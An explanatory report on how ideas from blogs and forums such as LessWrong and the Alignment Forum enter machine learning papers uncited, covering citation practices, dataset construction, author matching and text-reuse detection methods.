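# Tracing uncited ideas from blogs and forums into machine learning research

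## What counts as uncited influence?

Uncited influence occurs when a source shapes a paper but is missing from its reference list. In machine learning, that source may be another paper, a blog post, a forum thread or a comment. Many researchers write both papers and posts, sometimes about the same idea in the same month. By custom, papers cite mainly other papers, so an idea that began in a post can appear in the research literature with no sign of where it came from.

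Uncited influence is of particular interest in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because much of that field developed on public forums.

### The places involved

Blogs are the oldest of the relevant informal outlets. Ochsner and Pampel (2026), in *Requirements for a cooperative information infrastructure*, trace them to the late 1990s and describe them as public webpages with the newest entries at the top. Bloggers can publish an argument the day they think of it, without an editor's approval.

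LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning that started in 2009, became one of the main places for writing about the risks of AI. According to the wiki of the EA Forum (2020), the effective altruism movement's discussion site, LessWrong's more technical companion site, the Alignment Forum, replaced an older Agent Foundations Forum from around 2015. It opened as a trial in July 2018 and launched officially that October. By their own account, its founders were building a substitute for formal venues. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but they chose a forum because it offered "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

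Reddit hosts a large machine learning community where people discuss papers, often under pseudonyms. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run research blogs, and some of the results published there never become papers.

On the formal side, researchers post preprints, papers made public before or without peer review, on a server called arXiv. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts 2,823,623 arXiv papers across all fields from 1991 to about the autumn of 2025. The peer-reviewed conferences are far smaller. The best known, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), has 24,772 papers from 1987 to 2024. It is growing quickly. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,898 NeurIPS papers for 2020 and 5,287 for 2025. They also collected 3,257 papers for 2025 from ICML, the International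 Conference on Machine Learning.

Librarians use the term "grey literature" for written work that appears outside journals, reviewed conferences and commercial publishers. Garousi, Felderer and colleagues (2019), in *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research*, describe a scheme that grades such work by how well a reader can establish the author's expertise and how far the outlet controls its content under explicit rules. Government reports and white papers rank near the top. Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow rank in the middle, partly because other users can correct posts. Blogs rank at the bottom, with emails and tweets.

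These grades fit machine learning badly. A company research blog may have dozens of identifiable experts behind it, and the Alignment Forum restricts who can post. Another classification that Garousi and colleagues reproduce puts preprints and blogs in the same grey column, but machine learning authors treat the two very differently. Scholars traditionally avoided citing preprints because they weren't peer reviewed, but *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (2024) notes that citing them is now commonplace in machine learning. So the lack of peer review cannot by itself explain why an author who regularly cites preprints would leave a post out of a reference list.

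### What a citation is for

A citation lets a reader trace a claim back to its evidence and gives credit to whoever had the idea. Xu and colleagues call it a trust mechanism, because readers assume that the cited work exists and supports the claim, and they rarely check.

Sociologists disagree about why authors cite. *Interpreting "altmetrics"* (2015) sets out the main theories and examines how well they apply to blogs. On the normative theory, authors cite because the norms of science oblige them to acknowledge what they used. On the persuasion theory, they cite to persuade the reader, and will choose famous names to cite for that purpose. On a third view, a reference is a symbol that stands for a concept.

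The meaning of a missing citation depends on why authors cite. If they mostly follow the norm of crediting the work they used, a post's absence from the references is decent evidence that they didn't use it. If they mostly cite to persuade, they might leave out a forum they know the idea came from, because citing a pseudonymous commenter wouldn't impress reviewers. Both motives surely shape most reference lists, so a missing citation is weak evidence either way.

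Practical obstacles also play some part. Ochsner and Pampel report that scholarly blogs still lack standard procedures for keeping posts permanently findable and making them unambiguously citable. Rogue Scholar, a blog archive that opened in 2023, gives each post a DOI, the permanent identifier that journal articles carry, but it listed only 171 blogs in October 2025. The archive's operators accept that scholars rarely cite blog posts, and attribute this more to present habits than to any technical barrier. Their view is reasonable, since Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, can recognise a citation from an ordinary link in a reference list. It finds 22 citations to a single blog, Open Access News, which ran from 2003 to 2010 and joined the archive only in 2025.

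### Five routes without a citation

The most obvious form of uncited influence is copied wording. An author uses a sentence or distinctive phrase from a post in their paper, perhaps because they pasted it into their notes and later forgot that someone else wrote it. The shared wording is the evidence, and anyone with both texts can look for it.

Probably more often, an author reads a post, finds the argument useful, and restates it months later in their own vocabulary, with equations the post never had and quite possibly a new name for the central concept. Readers can't identify the source from the wording, but the paper may still use the same odd example or the same unusual sequence of steps.

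Some ideas become so widely known that people use them without naming their origin, and eventually without knowing it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." Machine learning papers that mention gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, almost never cite Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who described the method in 1847. A clear mention of a discovery without a citation to the work that introduced it is a hidden citation, and in physics these outnumber the formal citations to influential discoveries. Terms from forums can also become so familiar that papers use them without a citation, and this may happen sooner than with terms from journals because forum terms never had a customary reference.

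Some authors republish their own posts as papers. This can take an afternoon if they save the post as a PDF and upload it to arXiv, or well over a hundred hours if they add new writing, figures and references. If the paper does not cite the post, the influence is uncited by the letter of the definition, though the author has lost nothing. Commenters on the post may miss out on credit, because a reader who found the flaw in the first version or supplied the better example has no claim to authorship and may not even appear in the acknowledgements.

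In the remaining route, an idea reaches the author through an intermediary. A colleague mentions it over lunch, or a reviewer suggests an experiment, and the author never learns that the idea started in a post. AI systems are now intermediaries too. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of web text, including forums, and a model can offer an idea from that text without indicating its source. *Making AI citations count with Asta*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), argues that AI systems draw on researchers' work without always crediting it precisely, and that even when an answer cites a paper, nobody counts the citation. Ai2 has begun to release data on which papers its own research assistant, Asta, relies on most, but the data cover scientific papers and can't be used to trace ideas from posts.

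In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 researchers who use AI tools said they had cited papers an AI suggested without reading them. Those researchers at least had a reference to copy, but when an idea comes without one, even a scrupulous author has nothing to cite.

These routes can combine. A colleague may pass on a forum idea in the forum's exact words, or an author's own post may restate somebody else's comment. Searching only for shared wording will find copied sentences but miss nearly all other uncited influence.

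### Independent invention and plagiarism

In independent invention, two people reach the same idea without either drawing on the other, directly or through anyone else, so it belongs to none of these routes. It should be fairly common in machine learning, where thousands of researchers work on similar models with similar tools and run into the same problems in the same year. But it can look identical to a restated idea, because both involve an earlier post, a later paper with the same idea, and no citation. Similarity and the right order of dates are therefore not enough to establish influence. Establishing it requires evidence connecting the author to the post, or an experiment like the one in which Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley randomly chose which science articles to put on Wikipedia.

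Plagiarism is narrower than uncited influence. United States federal policy on research misconduct defines it as appropriating another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit. A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so an honest mistake does not qualify. Copied wording can be plagiarism, and so can a restated idea if the author knew whose it was. Using a term that is common across the field is not plagiarism, and a researcher who heard an idea from a colleague could not have credited a post they didn't know about. Whether uncited influence is plagiarism therefore depends mostly on what the author knew or remembered when writing. Comparing the two texts can show that influence is likely, but it seldom establishes what the author knew.

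### How much a reference list can leave out

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, who spent years criticising the use of citation counts to measure scientific merit, needed a definition of influence that did not require guessing what authors were thinking. They defined it as use that is evident in the text. If a paper's content makes it plain that the author used a piece of work, that work was an influence, whether or not it appears among the references. This definition is conservative, since it excludes the conversation that started a project and the half-remembered argument that left no visible trace, but two readers of the same paper can hope to agree on what influenced it.

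In *Problems of Citation Analysis* (2010) they applied it to biogeography, the study of where species live, and found large gaps between the works used and the works cited. One paper used 1,742 regional plant lists and cited none of them. It cited 85 other works, so its reference list held under 5 per cent of the works used. In another case, an author used 640 sources and cited 67, about one in ten.

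Those proportions don't imply that nine tenths of machine learning's influences go uncited, because the plant lists were data. A botanist pools hundreds of them to map a region, each contributes a few records, and no journal editor wants 1,742 extra lines of references. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a training set scraped from millions of webpages, whose writers nobody expects to see in a bibliography. But a paper usually rests on only a handful of ideas, so there is room to cite every one. The more basic finding that a reference list is a selection from what the author used, and can be a very small one, still applies.

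### How often machine learning papers cite posts

It would help to know what share of references in machine learning papers point to blogs or forums, but no published study appears to have measured this.

The nearest figure comes from *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, in which İlter (2026) looked for fabricated references in 50 survey papers on language models submitted to arXiv between September 2025 and January 2026. The automatic check set aside 261 of the 9,281 references (2.8 per cent) as grey literature, and İlter found 79 more by hand, "most often blog posts, model cards, technical reports and theses". The total of 340 is about 3.7 per cent of all the references, or roughly seven of the 186 in an average survey.

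Posts alone must account for less than that within the 340, since the category also includes software, datasets and ordinary webpages. The total is not quite an upper limit, though, because İlter's procedure first looked up each title in scholarly indexes and classed a reference as grey literature only if that failed. A blog post that happened to be indexed would therefore have been counted as a verified work. Surveys may also differ from research papers in what they cite. This evidence supports only a guess of a few per cent at most for this part of the field.

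Other counts are related to this question but measure something else. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations from machine learning and computer security conferences. Their software could not match the titles of 2,530 citations to any record, even after searching the open web, and 490 of these proved to be websites, blogs or code repositories. The 490 therefore exclude any post that was easy to find online. Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues (2026), in *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents*, classified by hand 2,338 links in 200 arXiv papers, 65 of them from computer science. They separated datasets, software and project pages, but grouped any blog posts with all the other links, which made up 79 per cent of the total.

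Their work also shows why a proper count would be laborious. Converting papers with GROBID, a widely used program for turning PDFs into structured text, lost 71 per cent of the links that began with a standard prefix such as "http". The best single method still lost 19 per cent. Many links are only clickable areas in the PDF and don't appear in the visible text. Others are in footnotes, which some citation studies ignore on principle. Even a formal reference to a post may be hard to attribute. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites an Alignment Forum post but names the forum as the author, so a search for the writer's name would miss it.

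Scholars in other fields do cite informal sources. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2017) found more than 800 journal articles and books, most presumably in social science, that cited posts on its blogs. In *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2021) found that 126 of 446 literature reviews from 2011 to 2018 had used grey literature or searched for it, and that about half of the links to it no longer worked.

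Even an exact rate at which machine learning papers cite blog and forum posts would not show how often those posts shape papers. If one reference in a hundred pointed to a post, posts might rarely shape papers, or they might often do so and authors rarely mention it. Telling these apart requires comparing particular posts with particular papers.

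## Which posts, papers and authors can be matched?

Comparing posts with papers requires a list of both. Each work should appear once, with its authors and the date it first became public. Errors in the list can distort later comparisons. For example, a post dated a year too early may seem to have inspired a paper that came before it.

### Collecting the texts

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) built an early large collection of alignment research for *Understanding AI alignment research*. It contains 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, along with blogs, books, reports, wikis and interview transcripts. They downloaded everything on the forum except event notices. For the papers, they extended a 2020 bibliography by hand, using other reading lists and a newsletter. They also downloaded more than 28,000 LessWrong posts, but only as a baseline, so their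 analysis doesn't count alignment posts that appeared only on LessWrong as alignment research.

To map the field, they turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They used a model called SPECTER, which produces 768 numbers from a title and abstract. Forum posts often lack an abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then ran k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups by assigning each point to the group with the nearest centre. They settled on five groups and labelled them based on who wrote the texts in each: agent alignment (systems that act in an environment), tool alignment (systems such as language models that turn an input into an output), alignment foundations, value alignment and AI governance.

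Theoretical work, which here includes foundations, value alignment and governance, appeared mostly on the forum, while applied work on agents and tools appeared mostly on arXiv. Some of this split may be an artefact, because the model may have grouped texts partly by style, separating formal abstracts from chatty opening paragraphs. But the authors' names fit the labels, even though the model never saw them. The robotics researchers Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel have the most texts in the agent group, and the forum regulars Stuart Armstrong and Scott Garrabrant have the most in foundations. The split is probably real, so anyone tracing a theoretical post into an applied paper should expect the vocabulary to change.

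The team also noticed that the number of arXiv papers in their collection fell sharply after 2019, and suspected that they had missed recent ones. So they trained a classifier to distinguish their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that the alignment papers cited. On papers held back from training, it reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means that, given a random alignment paper and a random paper from the other group, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four. Guessing would do so half the time.

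That AUC is decent, since the papers that alignment researchers cite are often close to alignment themselves. But when the team ran the classifier over arXiv's whole artificial intelligence section, it picked out 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had chosen by hand, and an unknown share of the 4,621 must be mistakes. The classifier also learned only to tell some papers from others, so its AUC doesn't measure how well anyone can match a post to a paper that drew on it.

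*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026), by a forum user called Corm, describes a newer database of nearly 4,000 papers. Corm first had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, find about 350 papers by searching for safety papers and existing lists of them. Corm then collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 in all. Claude read, summarised and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about AI safety. Corm acknowledges that this method under-represents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv page, and that it favours research close to the starting papers. The first limitation is serious for tracing uncited influence, because the search follows reference lists, which omit the posts of interest. The database is still useful as a list of papers to compare posts against.

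Other researchers have collected papers by organisation or by conference. The safety corpus in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes papers from 35 listed labs and from selected individuals, so it will tend to miss independent researchers, many of whom write on forums. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept the 6,442 that matched a safety or ethics keyword and that a language model then classified as relevant. They excluded preprints, partly to avoid counting the same work twice. That is sensible for their purpose, but tracing ideas requires preprints because they have earlier dates.

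StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* is a volunteer-maintained successor to the 2022 collection. Each entry has a title, a list of authors, the full text, a web address and a publication date, which is nearly everything needed to trace an idea. The dataset includes only selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum, and it leaves out comments. StampyAI describes it as a work in progress. The public copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, was still out of date in 2026. In a file listing from about August 2024, StampyAI's newest uploads were already nine months old. Running the project's public code is a better way to get current data.

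The best source for comments is *lesswrong 260509* (2026), a download of LessWrong from May 2026 with 45,933 top-level posts and 906,338 comments. It covers only one site and omits short-form entries. On LessWrong, 22,139 people have commented and 6,581 have written a top-level post, so a collection without comments leaves out most of the site's writers.

### Removing copies

The same text often exists at several addresses. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, the forum shares a database with LessWrong, and anything new on the forum automatically appears on LessWrong. Forum members can also promote a LessWrong post to the forum later. These copies are easy to merge because they are the same database entry.

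Copies on other sites are harder to find. Corm's post about the Claude database is on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, at different addresses and with different comments. Bloggers can also have their new entries copied to LessWrong automatically. In *Can I automatically cross post to LW via RSS*, a LessWrong staff member offers to set this up and says that most people who use it copy only entries with a particular tag. A blog may therefore contain relevant posts that never reached LessWrong.

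StampyAI's code reduces each web address to a standard form and skips any it has already processed. This catches a page listed under slightly different addresses but misses an essay posted on two sites. To find those, a tracer has to compare titles and then texts. Link posts, which are LessWrong entries that point to a page elsewhere, help somewhat because *lesswrong 260509* records the outside address for all 5,516 of them.

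Papers have copies too, usually a preprint and a conference version. Authors sometimes change the title between the two, so searching by title alone will miss some pairs. Comparing authors and abstracts will find most of these.

Grouping copies under one work is better than deleting them, because one copy may have the earliest date and another the comment thread where a reader suggested the idea that ended up in the paper.

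### Fixing the dates

The right date for a paper is normally that of its first arXiv version, since the conference proceedings may come out many months later. arXiv keeps a paper's successive versions with their dates, so a tracer can check whether a phrase was in the first version or the authors added it in a revision.

The right date for a post is that of its earliest public copy, which may not be the date on the page. The Alignment Forum started in July 2018, so any post there with an earlier date must have first appeared somewhere else, usually on LessWrong. Some dates are wrong. The earliest post in *lesswrong 260509* is dated 1 January 2005, four years before LessWrong opened. Even Overcoming Bias, the group blog LessWrong grew out of, began in 2006, according to LessWrong's own history. Somebody probably typed in the date by hand, or a program filled in a default.

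Edits are a bigger problem. Authors can change a post years after publishing it, and *lesswrong 260509* includes the posting date but not the date of the last edit. Suppose a post from 2019 and a paper from 2023 contain the same unusual sentence. If the post's author added that sentence in 2024, after reading the paper, then the paper influenced the post.

The remedy is to find old copies. Kirchner and colleagues published a version of their dataset that they had downloaded in June 2022. If the sentence is in that copy, it existed by then, before the paper. If the copy has the post but not the sentence, the 2019 posting date can't be used to date the sentence. Web archives can narrow the range of possible dates further. Where no old copy exists, the only safe date for a sentence is the day someone first saved the page containing it, which may be very late for much of LessWrong.

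### Linking accounts to people

A LessWrong account requires only a username, an email address and a password; a biography is optional. Many users go by their real names, and others link to a personal website that lists their papers. Sometimes an account holder announces "our new paper" in a post, and only one of the paper's authors fits the account. Each of these is decent evidence, and a careful tracer records which one supports each match, because a link the person has stated publicly deserves more trust than a resemblance between names.

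Some accounts will stay unmatched. The user "Diffractor", whose identity is undisclosed, wrote 44 of the texts in Kirchner and colleagues' foundations group, about 4 per cent of the group, and was its fifth most prolific author. One unmatched pseudonym can therefore leave a noticeable part of a small field's output unattributed. It would still be wrong to unmask people just to fill in missing data, so these authors can be recorded as "unknown".

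In *lesswrong 260509*, 1,510 posts (3.3 per cent) have no author, and the description of its fields shows one user per post and no field for co-authors. LessWrong does record co-authors, and abhayesian's dataset of posts by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt lists their usernames for each post. But the Alignment Forum didn't let all users add co-authors until 2019, so an older joint post may show only one name even on the site itself.

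Most people rely on an index such as OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, to decide which papers belong to which person. For *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, a study of AI-written text on arXiv, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) looked up about 138,000 computer science papers in OpenAlex and found 82 per cent of them. One of the researchers then checked 20 author profiles by hand and found errors in nine, most of which merged several people with similar names. With only 20 profiles, the true error rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds, but even a quarter would be bad. Elazar and Antoniak moved their results about authors to an appendix and added strong caveats.

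Merged profiles are especially harmful here because they create false links. If an index has merged a forum user with a chemist of the same name, it will list the chemist's papers under the forum user. Checking each match against the subject of the papers will catch that case, but two machine learning researchers with the same name are much harder to separate.

### Measuring author overlap

With the accounts matched, it is possible to calculate author overlap, the extent to which the same people write both the posts and the papers. Let A be the set of people who wrote the posts and B the set who wrote the papers. The number of people in both is |A∩B|, and the number in at least one is |A∪B|. There are two common measures:

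- Overlap coefficient = |A∩B| / min(|A|, |B|)
- Jaccard index = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

The overlap coefficient divides the number of people in both sets by the size of the smaller set. The Jaccard index divides it by the number in at least one of them. Both range from 0, when the sets share nobody, to 1. The Jaccard index reaches 1 only when the sets are identical, but the overlap coefficient also reaches 1 when the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

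In an invented field with 300 forum authors and 2,000 paper authors, 150 people belong to both groups. The overlap coefficient is 150/300, or 0.50. The union has 300 + 2,000 − 150 = 2,150 people, so the Jaccard index is 150/2,150, or about 0.07.

Half the forum's authors also write papers, but the Jaccard index is tiny, mostly because the sets differ so much in size. Even if all 300 forum authors wrote papers, the index would reach only 300/2,000, or 0.15. The overlap coefficient therefore better shows how closely a small forum is tied to a large literature, while the Jaccard index better shows whether the two communities are the same people. In this example, they clearly aren't.

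Matching errors change both the overlap coefficient and the Jaccard index. If 30 of the 150 people post under pseudonyms that nobody can link to their real names, the number of people found in both groups falls to 120 and the overlap coefficient to 0.40. The Jaccard index falls to about 0.055, partly because the union now counts each of those 30 people twice. If different people with the same name instead produce 20 false matches on top of the original 150, the overlap coefficient rises to about 0.57 and the Jaccard index to 0.08.

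Including contributors whom the record doesn't list can change the result more than either. Suppose that counting commenters raises the number of forum contributors from 300 to 1,000, of whom 250 write papers. There are now 100 more people who could carry an idea from the forum into a paper, but the overlap coefficient drops from 0.50 to 0.25, while the Jaccard index rises from 0.07 to 0.09. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing who was counted.

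The choice of forum authors matters for the same reason. According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 description, only about 50 to 100 members could post there without review, and most were established researchers at institutions. Nearly all of them may have written papers, in which case the overlap coefficient would be close to 1 largely because of how the group was selected. The coefficient would surely be far lower for all 6,581 people who have written a LessWrong post on any subject.

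Both measures also count a person with one post the same as a person with a hundred. In the foundations group of Kirchner and colleagues, the five most prolific people account for up to 444 of 988 texts, so it would be useful to also report the share of posts written by people who also write papers. Kirchner's team collected the necessary texts but counted each researcher's forum posts and arXiv papers together, so their published figures don't give the overlap.

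When a large share of a forum's authors also write papers, say half, they can carry ideas between the two. Many apparent borrowings will then be people republishing their own work, so studies of shared wording sort their matches by whether the two texts have an author in common.

Overlap cannot show that a particular idea moved from the forum into papers. Given how theory and applied work were divided between the forum and arXiv in 2022, some of the 150 people in the example quite likely write about different subjects in each place, such as decision theory on the forum and robot control in their papers. A low overlap does not rule out influence either, because anyone can read LessWrong without an account. A researcher who has read it for ten years and never posted will not appear in the forum's set.

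## Can shared wording show that a paper drew on a post?

A long, unusual run of shared wording is good evidence that two texts are connected, because people rarely write the same thirty uncommon words in the same order by chance. The paper may still have come first, or the wording in both may come from a third text, so a tracer has to check the dates and read the passages before concluding that the paper drew on the post. A lack of shared wording is much weaker evidence that the texts are unconnected, because ideas can be restated in different words.

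Researchers call it "text reuse" when two documents contain the same or nearly the same wording, whether or not anyone did anything wrong.

### Finding matches

The usual procedure starts with a program that converts the text to lower case and strips out punctuation and formatting, so that trivial differences don't hide a match. The program should also remove text that nobody would count as borrowed. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (Citron and Ginsparg, 2014) compared 757,000 arXiv papers with one another after removing the reference lists and, where possible, passages in quotation marks. Posts need extra care because those that discuss a paper often quote it at length, and those that announce one often include the abstract.

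The program then cuts each text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The phrase "a model may learn to hide its goals" has eight words, so it contains two 7-grams, one without the last word and one without the first. Citron and Ginsparg chose seven because shorter runs match too often by accident. For example, the six words "this paper is organized as follows" appear in tens of thousands of arXiv papers.

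The program then hashes each n-gram, using a fixed formula to turn it into a number. Identical n-grams always get the same number and different ones almost never do, so the program can compare numbers instead of text, which is faster.

Storing every hash for a large collection takes a lot of memory, so most large studies keep a sample. It is hard to sample two documents separately and still keep the same hashes from any passage they share. Keeping every tenth hash doesn't work, because one extra word at the start of a document shifts the position of every hash after it. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) proposed sliding a window along the sequence of hashes and keeping the smallest hash in each window.

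Suppose the window covers six hashes and a text's hashes begin 52, 31, 88, 14, 67, 90, 23, 45. The smallest hash in the first window is 14. The next two windows also contain 14 and nothing smaller, so the program stores only one of the eight hashes. Six consecutive 7-grams span twelve words. Any two documents that share twelve words in a row therefore share six hashes, and the program stores the smallest of them for both. With these settings, Citron and Ginsparg were certain to detect any shared run of twelve words and had some chance of detecting runs of seven to eleven. Winnowing reduced the number of hashes they stored by a factor of 3.6.

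They also dropped common phrases, defined as 7-grams found in papers by at least four unconnected groups of authors. This removes copyright notices and stock expressions, but in tracing posts it could also discard the best evidence, because a forum sentence that four separate teams had copied would count as a common phrase. It would be safer to drop a phrase only if it was already common before the post appeared.

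Finally, the program looks up each remaining hash in a table of the documents that contain it, and a person inspects the matches. The count alone can mislead, because sixty shared 7-grams may come from a single copied passage of 66 words, about three sentences, or from sixty scattered fragments of jargon.

### Comparing texts of different lengths

Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, defined two ways to measure how much two texts share. One is the Jaccard index, calculated here from sets of n-grams instead of sets of authors. The other is containment, the share of one document's n-grams that also occur in the other:

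Containment of A in B = |A∩B| / |A|

In an invented example, a post has 1,200 distinct 7-grams, a paper has 6,000, and they share 60. Together they have 1,200 + 6,000 − 60 = 7,140 distinct 7-grams, so the Jaccard index is 60/7,140, or about 0.008. The index is close to zero even though 60/1,200, or 5 per cent, of the post's 7-grams recur in the paper.

If the paper reproduced the entire post, the containment of the post in the paper would be 1, but the Jaccard index would be only 1,200/6,000, or 0.2, because most of the paper would still be other material. Containment therefore suits documents of unequal length, and most posts are much shorter than most papers. A tracer can also calculate containment in the other direction, where 60/6,000, or 1 per cent, of the paper's 7-grams occur in the post.

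MinHash, a method that grew out of Broder's work, estimates the Jaccard index without comparing the full sets. The idea is to put all possible n-grams in a random order and note which of each document's n-grams comes first. Every n-gram that appears in either document is equally likely to be the first overall. The two documents have the same first n-gram exactly when the first one overall appears in both, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard index. The share of matches across, say, 100 random orders therefore estimates the index. Each document is reduced to 100 numbers, which makes it practical to compare millions of documents.

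MinHash works well for finding an essay that someone posted on two sites, where the Jaccard index is close to 1. It would work poorly for finding the borrowing in the example, where the index is 0.008. 100 random orders would produce less than one agreement on average, and about 43 per cent of the time they would produce none.

Someone tracing posts probably doesn't need sampling. The 45,933 LessWrong posts in the May 2026 download would contain about 55 million 7-grams if each had as many as the invented post. Citron and Ginsparg stored 1.6 billion hashes in 12 gigabytes of memory, so an ordinary computer could hold all 55 million and count every shared 7-gram exactly.

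Small edits still easily defeat exact counting. A copied passage of 66 words contains 60 7-grams, and each word well inside the passage belongs to seven of them, so changing one such word removes seven matches and leaves 53. Changing every seventh word, nine in all, removes all 60, even though the other 57 words are unchanged.

### What arXiv papers share with one another

Citron and Ginsparg studied papers from 1991 to mid-2012. They sorted pairs of papers with overlapping text into three classes: those with a common author, those with no common author but where one paper cites the other, and those with neither. They also counted how many of 127,270 authors had substantial overlaps in a given share of their papers, leaving out reviews, theses and conference proceedings.

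| Relation between the two papers | Relative frequency | Authors with such overlap in more than 4% of their papers | Authors with such overlap in at least 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared author | about 100 | 51,060 | 14,020 |
| Cited | about 10 | 11,860 | 1,600 |
| Uncited | 1 | 1,010 | 210 |

Authors reused their own text about a hundred times as often as they reused a stranger's without citation. Much of this self-reuse is accepted practice, such as putting published papers into a thesis. Uncited reuse of strangers' text was concentrated among very few people. Under 1 per cent of authors had it in more than 4 per cent of their papers, whereas 40 per cent of authors reused their own text that often.

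The counts of authors include only fairly large overlaps. For papers by different authors, the minimum was 20 shared 7-grams after winnowing, or about seven sentences. A single copied run of 66 words would leave only about 17 shared 7-grams and would not count. One borrowed sentence, which may be more typical of what a paper takes from a forum, would be well below the minimum.

More importantly, the study cannot show how often papers copy posts, because Citron and Ginsparg excluded copied ideas and any source outside arXiv. A paper that took three paragraphs from a blog would have shown no overlap. If two papers had taken the same three paragraphs, the later one would have appeared to copy the earlier one. Citron and Ginsparg describe false matches of this kind, in which both authors used a source that was missing from the collection. The screen that arXiv introduced in 2011 to flag overlapping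 submissions also could not detect copying from sources outside arXiv. The study also ended before most of today's machine learning literature was written.

The three classes would still be useful for posts and papers if the tracer has matched forum accounts to authors. This matching is important because, if the hundredfold difference between self-reuse and uncited copying also holds between forums and papers, a tracer who mistook only 2 per cent of self-reuse for copying by strangers would triple the apparent number of uncited cases.

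### Paraphrases

Local alignment can find passages that someone copied and lightly edited. A program first finds short exact matches, called seeds. If several seeds lie close together in both documents, the program joins them into one longer passage, including the altered words in between. Two copied sentences with a new sentence between them therefore count as one case of reuse.

In *A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications*, Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues (2021) used this method on 4.2 million papers. Their seeds were 8-grams, and they joined any that lay within 250 characters of each other. When they tested the method on an older benchmark that included disguised copying, its precision (the share of reported matches that were real) was 0.93 and its recall (the share of real matches that it found) was 0.46. For summaries written by people, recall fell to 0.1.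 Alignment needs some seeds to survive, so with 8-grams it would find nothing in the 66-word passage with every seventh word changed. Shorter seeds could find a match there, but the tracer would have to accept more accidental matches.

It found 91 million cases of reuse in the full collection, most of them innocent. Many were in the last 5% of a paper, probably because acknowledgements, copyright notices and author contribution statements tend to use standard wording.

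Embeddings of single sentences or paragraphs can detect a paraphrase that has no seeds, because passages with similar meanings lie close together. But two paragraphs explaining gradient descent will also lie close together, even if neither author has read the other. Gienapp and colleagues avoided comparing meaning for this reason. They expected that, because scientists constantly work on each other's ideas, a search by meaning would mix natural agreement with reuse. This problem is likely to be severe for alignment research, where forum users and paper authors often discuss the same few questions.

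### Text rewritten by language models

Language models have made heavy paraphrasing nearly effortless. An author who asks a model to polish a draft containing notes copied from a post may remove the shared wording without meaning to hide anything.

PAN, a long-running series of public tests for detecting plagiarism and identifying authors, has measured how badly paraphrasing affects detection. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the organisers paired similar arXiv papers, had language models paraphrase paragraphs from one, and replaced paragraphs in the other with the results. A program that matched n-grams recovered 8 per cent of the reused text. The best embedding model recovered 82 per cent, but about two fifths of the text it flagged was not reused (precision 0.58).

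Some of the papers contained paragraphs that a language model had rewritten without drawing on the paired paper. An embedding method based on Llama, Meta's language model, flagged these paragraphs twice as often as the reused ones. The organisers suspect that the method could not distinguish reuse from the general similarity between papers on related subjects. The n-gram program had a precision of 0.59 on this test, compared with 0.99 on a set of plagiarism cases from 2012. Closely related papers may share a good deal of standard wording.

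In the next year's test, systems had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, report results for 200 papers that language models had written by merging two to four real ones. BM25, a standard search method that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, placed 58 per cent of the sources in its top ten results. An embedding model placed 45 per cent in its top ten. The winning team searched with one sentence at a time and combined word matching with embeddings, which raised the figure to 85 per cent.

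Rewriting therefore seems to break up seven-word runs while leaving many of the technical terms in place. These papers were easier than average, though, because the organisers had selected ones with recoverable traces of their sources. On a second set of 543 papers, not selected this way, BM25 found 55 per cent of the sources and the embedding model 53 per cent. Every paper in these tests also had sources to find, whereas most machine learning papers presumably copy no post. A search will return the ten closest posts anyway, so the results are only candidates for a person to check.

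Finding a text's source seems harder than recognising it. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers as research proposals, with instructions to disguise the source. Given a proposal and its source together, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised the copying about 89 per cent of the time. When they had to search an academic index for the source, GPT-4o succeeded 69 per cent of the time and Claude 51 per cent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 proposals tried on them. Every proposal was a rewrite, so the test doesn't measure how often these tools would wrongly flag original work. Posts would be even harder to find this way, since academic indexes mostly cover papers.

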